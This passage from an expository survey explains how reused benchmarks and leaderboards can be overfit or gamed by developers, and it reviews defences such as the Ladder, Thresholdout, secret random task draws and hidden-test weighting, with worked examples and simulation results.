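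The bound fails once developers use earlier scores to design the next system. Its proof adds up k small probabilities of error, one for each system, and this works only if the systems don't depend on which questions the evaluator drew. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first system could have received any of 1,001 scores, and a developer who saw the score might have built a different second system in response to each. The third system depends on two scores, so there could be about a million versions of it. The proof would have to cover all of them, because the questions used to grade the system also influenced which version the developer built. Statisticians call this reuse of data adaptive data analysis.

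Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a developer can gain from it with no skill at all. The developer fills in many answer sheets for a true/false test at random and submits them. About half score above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those, throws the others away, and makes a final sheet by taking the majority answer to each question among the sheets that remain. On 1,000 questions, a lucky sheet is right about 51.3% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. But the sheets are lucky on different questions, so a majority of several hundred is right much more often than any one of them. The expected scores are roughly:

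| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet (%) | Majority of the lucky sheets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 96 |

The developer's true performance stays at 50%, because the final sheet does not help with new questions. In general, the best single sheet gains about √(log k / n), while the majority gains about √(k/n) until it approaches a perfect score. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which ones counted. The score on those 4,000 rose rapidly with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

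An organiser would probably notice thousands of random submissions, but an honest analyst can also overfit a holdout through ordinary work. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such an analyst in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a dataset of random noise, with 10,000 variables and a yes/no label for each case. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, then followed seemingly good practice by keeping only those whose correlation had the same sign in a holdout of 10,000 cases. A simple model built from 500 of these variables was over 63% accurate on the holdout, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst tested the model on the same holdout used to choose its variables.

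Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient scoring method can give accurate scores to many more than n² adaptively chosen systems, where n is the number of examples in the test set. An evaluator who wants to keep using a test therefore can't give every developer an accurate score for every submission.

### The Ladder: announcing only clear improvements

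Blum and Hardt observe that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, say 2 points, and remembers the best score announced so far, say 80%.
2. A developer submits a new system, and the evaluator scores it on the hidden test without revealing the result.
3. If the new score beats the old best by more than 2 points, the evaluator announces it, rounded to a multiple of 2. A score of 82.6% becomes 82%.
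4. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old best, 80%. The developer cannot tell whether the new system scored 81.5% or 60%.

Most random answer sheets now give the developer no information. The announced score rises in steps of 2 points, so it can rise only about 50 times, however many systems the developer submits. A proof therefore has far fewer possible histories of announced scores to cover. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the announced best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm, so a developer gains little by submitting more. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between these two bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4.

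For a test of ordinary size, the Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of step size gives 95% confidence that the announced best score is within about 36 points of the truth. With a million questions, the margin would be less than 4 points. The proof covers the worst possible attacker, but the Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt adapted the random-guess attack to it, keeping only the sheets that raised the announced score, and the bias was small.

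The experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares the new system with the previous best question by question, and reports a new score only if the lead exceeds the standard error of the difference. For two systems that disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions, that threshold is about 1 percentage point. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. Only a few places in the top ten changed, so the method has little drawback for ranking finished systems.

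It gives developers less useful feedback. An honest developer who makes five real improvements of half a point each may see no change for several submissions, and cannot tell which improvements helped. A developer whose latest idea made the system much worse doesn't find out either.

The Ladder limits what a developer can learn through one account, but a developer may hold several. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, a method that does not depend on who owns which account.

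The other weakness is that modern leaderboards report many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards where users choose how to weight several criteria. Suppose that on two tasks, three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is the best under some weighting, so each would earn an announcement. With a fixed number of criteria, the test still needs only about log k questions for k submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, it needs about √k questions, as many as if the evaluator had to answer every submission accurately.

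Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random routers, programs that send each question to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so it demonstrates a vulnerability rather than a known practice among developers.

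Ordinary developers may do less damage because they already behave a little like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following its rule. This could explain why Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting on Kaggle, but Allouah and Duchi's results give reason not to assume the same for leaderboards with many criteria.

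### Thresholdout: answering only when the training data mislead

The Ladder is meant for competitions. Dwork and colleagues wanted to help a single analyst who has to check many intermediate results, including ones that set no record. Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, uses the training data, which the analyst can see anyway, to avoid revealing the hidden data:

1. The evaluator sets a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many times the holdout may correct the analyst.
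2. The analyst asks for the accuracy of a model. The evaluator calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than the tolerance, the evaluator returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the evaluator returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

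The evaluator also adds noise to the tolerance, so that the analyst can't work out the exact holdout score by submitting models close to the limit. The noise provides differential privacy, a property from research on protecting personal data, which means that changing any single holdout item would hardly change the probability of any answer. The analyst learns very little about individual items, so a model fitted to the answers can't closely fit the peculiarities of those items.

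Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget of corrections runs out. The number of questions the analyst may ask can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. As with the Ladder, the constants are very large. By the formula in the proof, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of ten corrections and 95% confidence, takes about 17 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiments than the proof requires. With a holdout of 10,000, Thresholdout still stopped the analyst from finding patterns in purely random data. In another dataset, where 20 of the 10,000 variables carried information, the analyst found a good model.

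An honest analyst loses some precision, because a reported accuracy may be off by as much as the tolerance. An analyst whose models rarely overfit can continue almost indefinitely, but frequent overfitting will use up the budget of corrections. This is a sensible way to ration information about the holdout, but it suits language models poorly. If a model has memorised the public questions, its public and hidden scores will differ on every submission, and each submission will use up a correction. Several developers sharing one budget would also have to trust each other, since any of them could exhaust it.

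Truong and Koyejo adapt the idea to benchmarks. Their evaluator publishes a reference set, draws a new hidden set each round, and reveals the hidden score only if it differs noticeably from the reference score. With their suggested settings, noise alone triggers a reveal about 5% of the time for an honest developer, who therefore learns about the hidden tests 20 times more slowly. They caution that noise only delays learning, and that a developer can still discover which kinds of task the evaluator prefers.

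### Simpler limits and their price

Most organisers use simpler rules, most commonly a limit on submissions, which works well on a small scale. On a test of 1,000 questions, the majority trick gains about 3 points with 20 random answer sheets, instead of 21 with 1,000 sheets. The limit has to hold across accounts, and across years if the test stays in use. It also prevents honest developers from trying more ideas, which hurts most in the early stages, when they have many to compare.

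**Rounding scores** gives limited protection. Kaggle rounded to 0.00001 at the time of Blum and Hardt's study, but on 4,000 questions a single answer changes the score by 0.00025, so the rounding hid nothing. Much coarser rounding doesn't necessarily help either, because the proof for the random-guess attack still applies if scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions. Rounding that coarse would already hide many real improvements from an honest developer.

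Kaggle also uses **delayed release**, basing the final ranking on a part of the test that it keeps back until the end. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard*, a 2017 paper on extracting answers from reported scores, recommends ranking contestants strictly on examples for which the scoring system has never reported accuracy. This stops contestants from learning anything about the final test, however many submissions they make. But they must choose their final entry using other evidence, which may mislead them. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one competitor's Kaggle record, in which the entry with the best private score, 0.860, scored 0.844 on the public part, while other entries reached 0.856. Choosing by public score would have discarded the best private entry. The example slightly overstates that entry's quality, because picking the best private score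 afterwards also selects for luck.

Delaying the release of scores also works only once for each set of test items. After the organiser publishes the final scores, contestants can use them to prepare for the next competition, and the same problem recurs if that competition reuses the items.

The remaining option is to **retire items** after use and replace them. Dwork and colleagues say that before Thresholdout, collecting a fresh holdout after each round of feedback was the only known safe approach. Retiring items lets developers receive exact scores, because the evaluator won't reuse the questions. But developers can't compare new scores directly with old ones unless the evaluator has matched the difficulty of the two sets. Fresh items are also scarce, and dividing a fixed supply makes each score noisier. If an evaluator splits 1,000 questions into ten sets of 100 and uses each set once,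 the standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 1.3 points to 4. A real improvement of 5 points would usually be detectable with 1,000 questions but could easily go undetected with 100.

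## When does random choice of tasks reward broad improvement?

Replacing used questions stops developers from learning the answers, but developers can still raise their scores by training for the kinds of question they expect. If a benchmark consists of English multiple-choice questions, a developer gains nothing on it by improving its model's Swahili, even if many users need it. Hiding the questions changes this only if the developer is also unsure what kinds of task will come up. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game and identifies when such uncertainty leads a developer to train broadly.

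### The evaluation game

In the game, a task f can be anything from a single question to a whole benchmark, and f(θ) is the score of model θ on it. Each task has a social relevance μ(f), the share of real use that it represents. True performance is the average score, weighted by relevance:

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

Neither side knows every task. The evaluator knows some, and the developer knows some, possibly including tests it has built for itself. Truong and colleagues think that developers are often better informed, and mention OpenAI's investment in difficult benchmarks such as FrontierMath. The game has three steps:

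1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer decides how to train its model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, tests the model and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high published score. The evaluator wants high true performance.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks in the first step, the developer trains for that set, because no other task affects its score. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set, the developer's best choice can differ from the best one for society. The proof adds an important task outside the set, on which a different model does best. But society would lose nothing if practice on the published tasks improved everything else equally.

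Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random. If the developer assigns probability π(f) to task f being drawn, it expects a score of Σ π(f) · f(θ). This is the formula for true performance with π in place of μ. If the developer's beliefs match social relevance, the model with the highest expected score is also the best one for society.

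Suppose there are four equally relevant kinds of task, and a developer who spends a share x of its training on one kind scores √x on it. Spending all of its training on one kind would give a score of 100%, and spending a quarter would give 50%. The evaluator has tests for only two kinds. If it publishes them, the developer splits its training between those two and scores 71% on the tests, but its true performance, averaged over all four kinds, is only 35% because it scores zero on the other two. If the evaluator keeps the tests secret and the developer thinks all four kinds are equally likely to be tested, it splits its training equally among them. Its test score falls to 50%, but its true performance rises to 50% because it has also trained for the two kinds that the evaluator can't test.

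Only the secrecy changes the developer's behaviour here. A task drawn at random from the secret list gives the same score on average as the whole list, so a developer who cares only about the expected score would train the same way for either test. If the list were public, the developer would train only for the tasks on it, even if the test drew from it at random. Drawing a few tasks at a time is useful because it keeps the rest of the list secret for later rounds.

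### How strong is the guarantee?

A developer's beliefs will never match social relevance exactly. Truong and colleagues measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences |μ(f) − π(f)|. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no task in common. They prove that

lost true performance ≤ 4B × distance

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. If scores run from 0% to 100%, B can be as much as 100 points.

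True performance is an average of task scores, so the loss can never exceed B. The bound of 4B times the distance is therefore informative only if the distance is below one quarter. A slightly more careful proof replaces 4B with 2B. The loss is at most the sum, over tasks f, of (μ(f) − π(f)) times the difference between the best model's score and the chosen model's score on f. No such difference exceeds B, so the sum is at most 2B times the distance, which is informative if the distance is below one half.

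Even modest errors can use up much of this margin. If coding is 20% of what users need but a developer expects it to be 50% of the test, the distance is at least 0.3. The original bound then guarantees nothing, and the tighter one allows a loss of 60 points.

The loss may be far smaller than the bound. In the example with four kinds of task, suppose the developer assigns a probability of 30% to each of two kinds and 20% to each of the others. The distance is 0.1, so the original bound allows a loss of 40 points, but true performance falls by only about 1 point. The theorem covers the worst case, and it is better evidence that accurate beliefs help than of how much inaccurate ones reduce performance.

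### Each round gives away part of the pool

A score from a single task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a pool of N, the variance of the average score is

(σ²/k) · (N − k)/(N − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. When k is much smaller than N, this is close to σ²/k. A larger draw makes the score more reliable, but in the game the developer sees which tasks the evaluator used, so after t rounds it has seen kt of them, counting repeats. Its beliefs shift from what society needs towards what the evaluator tends to test, and it begins to specialise. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most 4B · kt/(kt + |F|), where |F| is the number of possible tasks. This reaches B, and so stops being informative, when kt is a third of |F|.

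Suppose a model passes 80% of 3,000 possible pass-or-fail tasks, so the standard deviation of its task scores (σ) is 40 percentage points. The evaluator's pool is much larger than any single draw.

| Tasks per round | Standard error (points) | Rounds until the bound is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 8 | 40 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 |

An evaluator who publishes weekly results from 100 tasks would lose the theorem's guarantee after ten weeks, though the developer may not have learned to exploit the test by then.

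The formula assumes that the developer starts with the right beliefs and holds them as firmly as if they were based on |F| earlier observations. If they were based on 300 observations instead of 3,000, the guarantee would end after 100 tasks, or one round of the largest test in the table. However, an evaluator who publishes only scores and keeps the drawn tasks secret reveals less in each round.

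Learning about the pool does harm only because the pool differs from what users need. New questions of the same kinds prevent memorisation, but they leave this difference in place, and developers can still learn which kinds come up. Truong and colleagues therefore conclude that the evaluator must keep adding neglected kinds of task. In their model, the evaluator finds a gap in each round, for instance through user complaints, and gives a share ρ of the pool's weight to tasks close to it. This makes the pool more representative and the developer's old observations less useful. The developer's knowledge then levels off at the equivalent of about k/ρ tasks, where k is the number of tasks per round. With 100 tasks per round and a ρ of 10%, that is 1,000 tasks, however many rounds follow.

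Few evaluators correct their task pools quickly. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large collection of language model benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. Integrating tests may therefore slow evaluators more than writing them does.

### A simulation built on MMLU-Pro

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues took the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used a statistical model to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed no more than four of the skills, and the simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

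In a single round, publishing tasks kept true performance below the optimum, no matter how many the evaluator published. When the draw was secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills came close to the optimum if it could practise on enough sample tasks. The advantage of secrecy shrank as the developer knew about fewer skills. This follows from the theory, because a developer who knows only the evaluator's four skills has nothing else to train for.

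The researchers also simulated 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction rates of 10% and 20%, the loss rose and then declined. Even without correction, the loss in any one round stayed below 1 percentage point for draws of up to 32 tasks, long after the theoretical bound had become uninformative.

Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, by adding the variance of the score to the bound on the loss and minimising the sum:

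k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

They describe it as a serviceable rule, but it did not predict the simulation results well. At a correction rate of 1%, the formula gave about 10 tasks, and the best number in the simulation was 3. At 10%, it gave about 12, and the best number was 34, although many other values did almost as well. These figures also assume σ = √2, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With σ = 0.4, as in the table above, the formula gives 1 task at the 1% rate and 3 at the 10% rate, which would leave a standard error of at least 23 points. The results are this noisy because the formula gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost performance. An evaluator who needs a reliable ranking would have to give variance more weight.

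The experiment shows what the theory predicts when tasks overlap fairly realistically. It is not evidence about how companies behave, because the simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions. The researchers also set small skill contributions to zero, which separates the skills more cleanly than in the original data and probably makes narrow training look more harmful.

### Vague rules and cautious workers

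The idea of keeping people uncertain so that they prepare for everything is much older than AI benchmarks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed something similar in 2004 for England's National Health Service, where hospitals were gaming published performance indicators.

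Ederer and colleagues study a worker with two tasks, one of which is easier for that worker. Only the worker knows which. The employer needs both done, but under any transparent, simple linear pay formula, at least some workers neglect the harder task. The employer can instead promise to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task to reward more highly.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours and produces 1 unit per hour on task A but only 0.8 on task B. A coin toss decides which task counts for 75% of the pay and which for 25%. If the worker spends all the time on A, the weighted result is 75 or 25, an average of 50. If the worker splits the time equally, the result is 47.5 or 42.5, an average of 45. A worker who cares only about the average ignores B, just as they would if the weights were fixed and equal. A cautious worker may split the time, giving up 5 units on average to avoid the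 risk of getting only 25.

The coin toss therefore works only on workers who dislike risk, and the employer has to pay them extra for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the worker is not risk-averse enough, if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. The coin toss does better than every transparent contract they consider if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if the worker is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance accurately.

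In *Strategic Evaluation*, random choice of tasks works even if the developer doesn't dislike risk, because the evaluator wants a high average. If progress on one task takes a lot of resources, a developer with accurate beliefs may neglect that task and still produce the highest average. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where strong results on most tasks may not make up for one dangerous weakness. An evaluator who wants balance would also need developers to dislike risk, or would have to give weak results extra weight in the score.

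### Competition can reward a gamble

AI companies may gamble if most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. In the example with four kinds of task, suppose that ten developers compete and nine spread their training evenly, scoring 50% on everything. If the tenth does the same, it has a one in ten chance of winning. If it puts all its training into one kind, it scores 100% whenever the evaluator draws that kind, so its chance rises to one in four. When the evaluator draws ten tasks instead of one, the specialist needs at least six of its own kind to win outright, which happens only about 2% of the time. Drawing very few tasks therefore leaks little, but it can encourage developers to gamble.

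In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model rivalry between developers as a game in which they are rewarded by rank. They prove that under current benchmarks this game generally has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. A developer just behind a rival can gain by training a little more for the benchmark, which gives the rival a reason to respond.

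Chen and colleagues recommend giving models equal training before testing, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed, rather than relying on secrecy, because further preparation then brings much smaller gains. In a case study, they gave five Qwen models 3,000 steps each of such training. A developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which developers don't train for the benchmark at all and the ranking is correct. However, they summarise each model's ability relevant to the benchmark in a single number. If the benchmark omits an important skill, equal preparation doesn't reward work on that skill.

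### Who loses when the rule is random or hidden?

Randomness and secrecy can also harm developers whose models deserve to pass. With a pass mark of 75%, a model that passes 80% of all the tasks in the pool would fail a test of 25 randomly drawn tasks about 22% of the time, and a test of 100 tasks about 9% of the time. Using the same draw for every developer makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't help a good model that happens to be weak on the drawn tasks.

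Researchers have examined this problem in strategic classification, the study of decisions about people who can change how they appear, such as applicants for loans or university places. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified. An unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one by giving up something worth half as much as being accepted. Under any rule without randomness, everyone gets the same result, so half the decisions are wrong. If the institution instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, unqualified applicants gain nothing by imitating, and 75% of decisions are correct.

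No qualified applicant loses out in that example, but in other cases some do. Braverman and Garg also describe applicants with scores from 1 to 100, who are qualified if they have at least 50. Raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed pass mark of 52 would accept all the qualified applicants and no others, but those with 50 or 51 points would have to waste effort reaching it. A random rule could accept a third of applicants with 49 points, two thirds of those with 50 and everyone above that. Nobody would then gain by raising their score, but a third of applicants with 50 points would be rejected despite being qualified.

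By Braverman and Garg's measure, which subtracts the wasted effort of qualified applicants from accuracy, the random rule is better. An applicant rejected by lot may reasonably disagree, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical results for identical applicants. The random rule is also unstable. Once everyone is honest, the institution can make more accurate decisions by returning to a fixed pass mark of 50, so applicants must trust it not to. An evaluator faces a similar temptation, because testing on its whole pool gives a more accurate score today but exposes the pool for later rounds. (Audits offer a way to deter gaming without accepting or rejecting anyone by lot.)

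*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes between revealing a random choice before people respond and revealing it only afterwards. For a benchmark, the draw of tasks must stay unknown until training is over. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that random choice is most likely to help when several rules are about equally accurate but rely on different information. By analogy, an evaluator would want several good sets of tasks that require different preparation, so that training for one set is not enough.

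A hidden rule can be unfair even without a random draw. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a lender who expects applicants to improve their applications and sets a stricter standard to compensate. If the standard is secret, qualified applicants may improve the wrong things or improve too little. Using 20,222 applications from the lending website Prosper, the researchers simulated how applicants would respond after seeing other people's results. Secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Among qualified applicants who would have been accepted under an open rule, the least informed were rejected about half the time.

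These figures come from one strict lending rule, and Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy. But a similar problem could arise in AI evaluation. If an evaluator raises the pass mark because it expects developers to prepare for the test, a newcomer may fail despite having a good model, because it knows less than established companies about what to prepare for.

### Is the developer's guess likely to be right?

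The case for secret tasks depends on developers expecting a broad test that roughly matches what users need, and they may not expect one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that hidden tasks may closely resemble those in the training data. Developers also know that evaluators prefer tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding problems and multiple-choice questions. They can reasonably expect hidden tests to contain more of these, and fewer long, poorly defined projects, than real use does.

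A secret test gives a company no reason to fix a rare safety problem it has found in its own model if it is confident that no evaluator can detect the problem. Secrecy would motivate a fix only if the company overestimated what the evaluator knows, and repeated rounds of testing gradually correct that mistake. Secrecy also provides no direct incentive to fix problems that neither side knows about.

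The evaluator's hidden tasks can also be unrepresentative. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, hiding the tasks widened the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 3 of 13 benchmarks. One was a clinical benchmark that mainly tested knowledge. Its hidden version gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated companies had already developed further. Their scores therefore rose, although their models were no more useful to clinicians.

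The same simulation shows that the gap can shrink without the models improving. When Dave and colleagues simulated companies that followed fixed rules, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from the different scoring. The effect of changes in the models' abilities was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. However, these companies couldn't tell public benchmarks from private ones, so they couldn't respond to secrecy by training more broadly.

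Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always measurable or consistent. An evaluator can still influence those beliefs, for example by announcing a wide range of possible tasks and sometimes testing the less likely ones. If some of the announced kinds of task never come up, developers will eventually notice and stop preparing for them.

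## How much of the score should come from hidden tests?

An evaluator who runs both public and hidden tests has to decide how much each should count. With a hidden weight of h, the final score is

final score = (1 − h) × public result + h × hidden result

where 1 − h is the public weight. In the earlier example, where the gaming developer's public result was 5 points too high, every 10 percentage points of hidden weight take half a point off the measurement gap, until nothing is left of it at 100%. This seems to favour hiding the whole test, but it assumes that the hidden result is accurate and that participants don't leave when the rules change.

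### A short proof that rests on one condition

In the revised version of their federated learning paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Kim and colleagues prove that moving weight from public to hidden tests cannot increase the room for gaming. The proof assumes that, on average, a participant's hidden result changes only if true performance changes, and in the same direction.

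A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a participant games, which changes the public result by a points and the hidden result by b points. Gaming doesn't raise true performance, so under the condition b is zero or negative. The final score changes by

(1 − h) × a + h × b

If a is positive, raising h moves weight from a positive number to one that is zero or negative, so the total falls. If a is zero or negative, gaming doesn't raise the total at any value of h. The largest possible gain from gaming therefore cannot grow as h rises.

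Kim and colleagues state their result in terms of a Manipulability Index. For every possible change in a participant's behaviour, they divide the gain in score by the gain in true performance plus a small constant, and the index is the largest of these ratios. Their proof considers only changes that don't affect true performance, but the index also counts honest improvements. A larger hidden weight increases the score gain from improving a skill that only the hidden tests cover, so the index could rise with hidden weight, at least where the public tests leave almost nothing to game. The simple version avoids this problem because it covers only gaming.

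Hidden weight can also reduce the amount of gaming, because gaming costs effort and now earns less. An earlier version of the paper has a formula for this, in which the main term shrinks with the square of the public weight. To see where the square comes from, suppose that each point of final score is worth 1 unit to a developer, and that inflating the public result by z points costs z²/10 units. The developer then chooses the z that brings the most profit:

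| Public weight | Inflation of the public result (points) | Gap in the final score (points) | Gap if the developer had not reacted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Halving the public weight halves the inflation and also halves its effect on the final score, so the gap falls to a quarter.

All of this depends on the condition about hidden results, which real tests often fail to meet. If a developer practises the format of a test, the public and hidden results may both rise by 5 points, and the gap is 5 points at any hidden weight. If a developer has obtained the hidden answers, the hidden result could be inflated by 15 points and the public one by 5. A hidden weight of 50% would then raise the gap from 5 points to 10. The gap is (1 − h) × a + h × b, where a and b are now the inflation of the public and hidden results. Increasing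 the hidden weight reduces the gap only if the hidden result is less inflated than the public one.

### A more accurate score and a worse outcome

Kim and colleagues also simulated a federated learning system with hidden weight, and the results are less encouraging than the proof. They measure the damage by the Price of Gaming, the fraction of honest welfare lost to gaming. Welfare here is the shared model's performance on the data that matter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest welfare is the welfare when no participant games the system, which researchers can measure in a simulation by running it again, but which a real operator would have to estimate.

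When all participants were honest, welfare, the score and the participation rate were all 0.952. When 30% were gaming, welfare fell to 0.325 and the score to 0.358, while 64% of participants still took part. The measurement gap is a poor guide to this damage, because it was only 0.033 even though the Price of Gaming was 0.658, meaning that about two thirds of the attainable welfare was lost. Kim and colleagues say the score and participation still look healthy in this situation. That description is too favourable, because the score fell by more than half, although an operator who had never seen the honest system might not know what score to expect.

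They then changed the public weight in five steps, keeping the gaming participants, the reward rule, the audits and the penalties the same. The first and last steps gave these results:

| | Public weight 1.0 | Public weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement gap | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| Welfare | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| Participation | 0.673 | 0.603 |
| Price of Gaming | 0.642 | 0.675 |

The score became about five times as accurate, but the system it measured got worse. The rules of the simulator explain both changes.

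The gap is smaller mostly because the hidden part of the score follows welfare by design. Only the public part can be inflated, so the gap at each step is roughly 0.055 times the public weight. This result illustrates the formula for the mixed score but is not independent evidence for it.

Welfare fell because participants left. Each one takes part only if the expected payoff exceeds a personal threshold, and rewards rise with the score. The inflated score had raised everyone's rewards, so removing the inflation lowered them, even for honest participants. The score, which is welfare plus the gap, fell from 0.399 to 0.320. As participants left, the shared model lost their contributions, which lowered the score and the rewards further. Welfare divided by participation stayed close to 0.51 throughout, so welfare fell in proportion to participation.

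The simulation also leaves out the main benefit of hidden weight, which is that participants game less when gaming benefits them less. Kim and colleagues give their gaming participants a fixed strategy. (In one passage of the paper, both types of participant respond to the current rules, but the steady ratio of 0.51 suggests that those who stayed behaved much as before.) In the table of profits above, a developer who could respond cut the inflation by 80% when the public weight fell to 20%. If the simulated participants had done the same, welfare might have risen.

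The decline also depends on keeping the reward rule fixed. An operator that removes 5 points of inflation from the score could raise the payment per point, which might keep honest participants from leaving. That would require more money, and gaming participants would also earn more for each point. Kim and colleagues recommend combining hidden tests with audits and changes to rewards, because they found that hidden weight alone didn't guarantee an improvement. The simulation shows that an operator shouldn't take a shrinking gap as proof of success without also watching participation.

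This doesn't contradict the proof, even though less room for gaming went with a higher Price of Gaming. The proof is about what a participant can gain by gaming and doesn't consider who decides to stay. Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the Price of Gaming that shrinks with the Manipulability Index, but it applies only near the honest outcome, and a smaller upper limit doesn't mean that the actual loss is smaller.

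Kim and colleagues averaged the results over several random seeds, but they don't report how many. They give no error bars or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how the 0.033 increase in the Price of Gaming compares with the random variation. They do mention that individual runs varied and that the general pattern held under other reasonable settings. The direction of the effect is plausible because it follows from the participation rule, but its size depends on thresholds and rewards the researchers chose.

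Participation matters less in some other settings. A company that needs a regulator's approval to sell its model has much less choice than a hospital in a voluntary research consortium, which can leave if the rewards shrink. A stricter test would have to be very burdensome before the company gave up the market.

### Hiding a test does not widen it

Kim and colleagues also trained a real, though small, model on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided the training pictures among 30 simulated participants, who trained a shared image classifier for 40 rounds. The visible score was the model's accuracy on five of the classes. They defined true performance as its accuracy on the other five, measured on hidden pictures. In one run all the participants were honest, and in the other 30% of them discarded or heavily down-weighted their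 pictures of the five classes that the visible score left out.

| Accuracy (%) | All honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score, five classes | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| The other five classes | 89.8 | 86.2 |
| All ten classes | 87.7 | 88.8 |

Gaming raised the visible score by more than 10 points and lowered accuracy on the neglected classes by 3.6 points, a Price of Gaming of 4%. The loss was much smaller than in the simulation, where participants could also leave. In this experiment, all 30 took part in every round.

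Average accuracy across all ten classes rose slightly. If users needed every class equally, true performance would have improved, and the Price of Gaming would be about −1.3%. Whether the same behaviour counts as gaming or as a small improvement therefore depends on how true performance is defined. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the neglected classes to represent cases such as minority groups or safety-critical situations, where a good average isn't enough. An evaluator has to define true performance before calculating the Price of Gaming.

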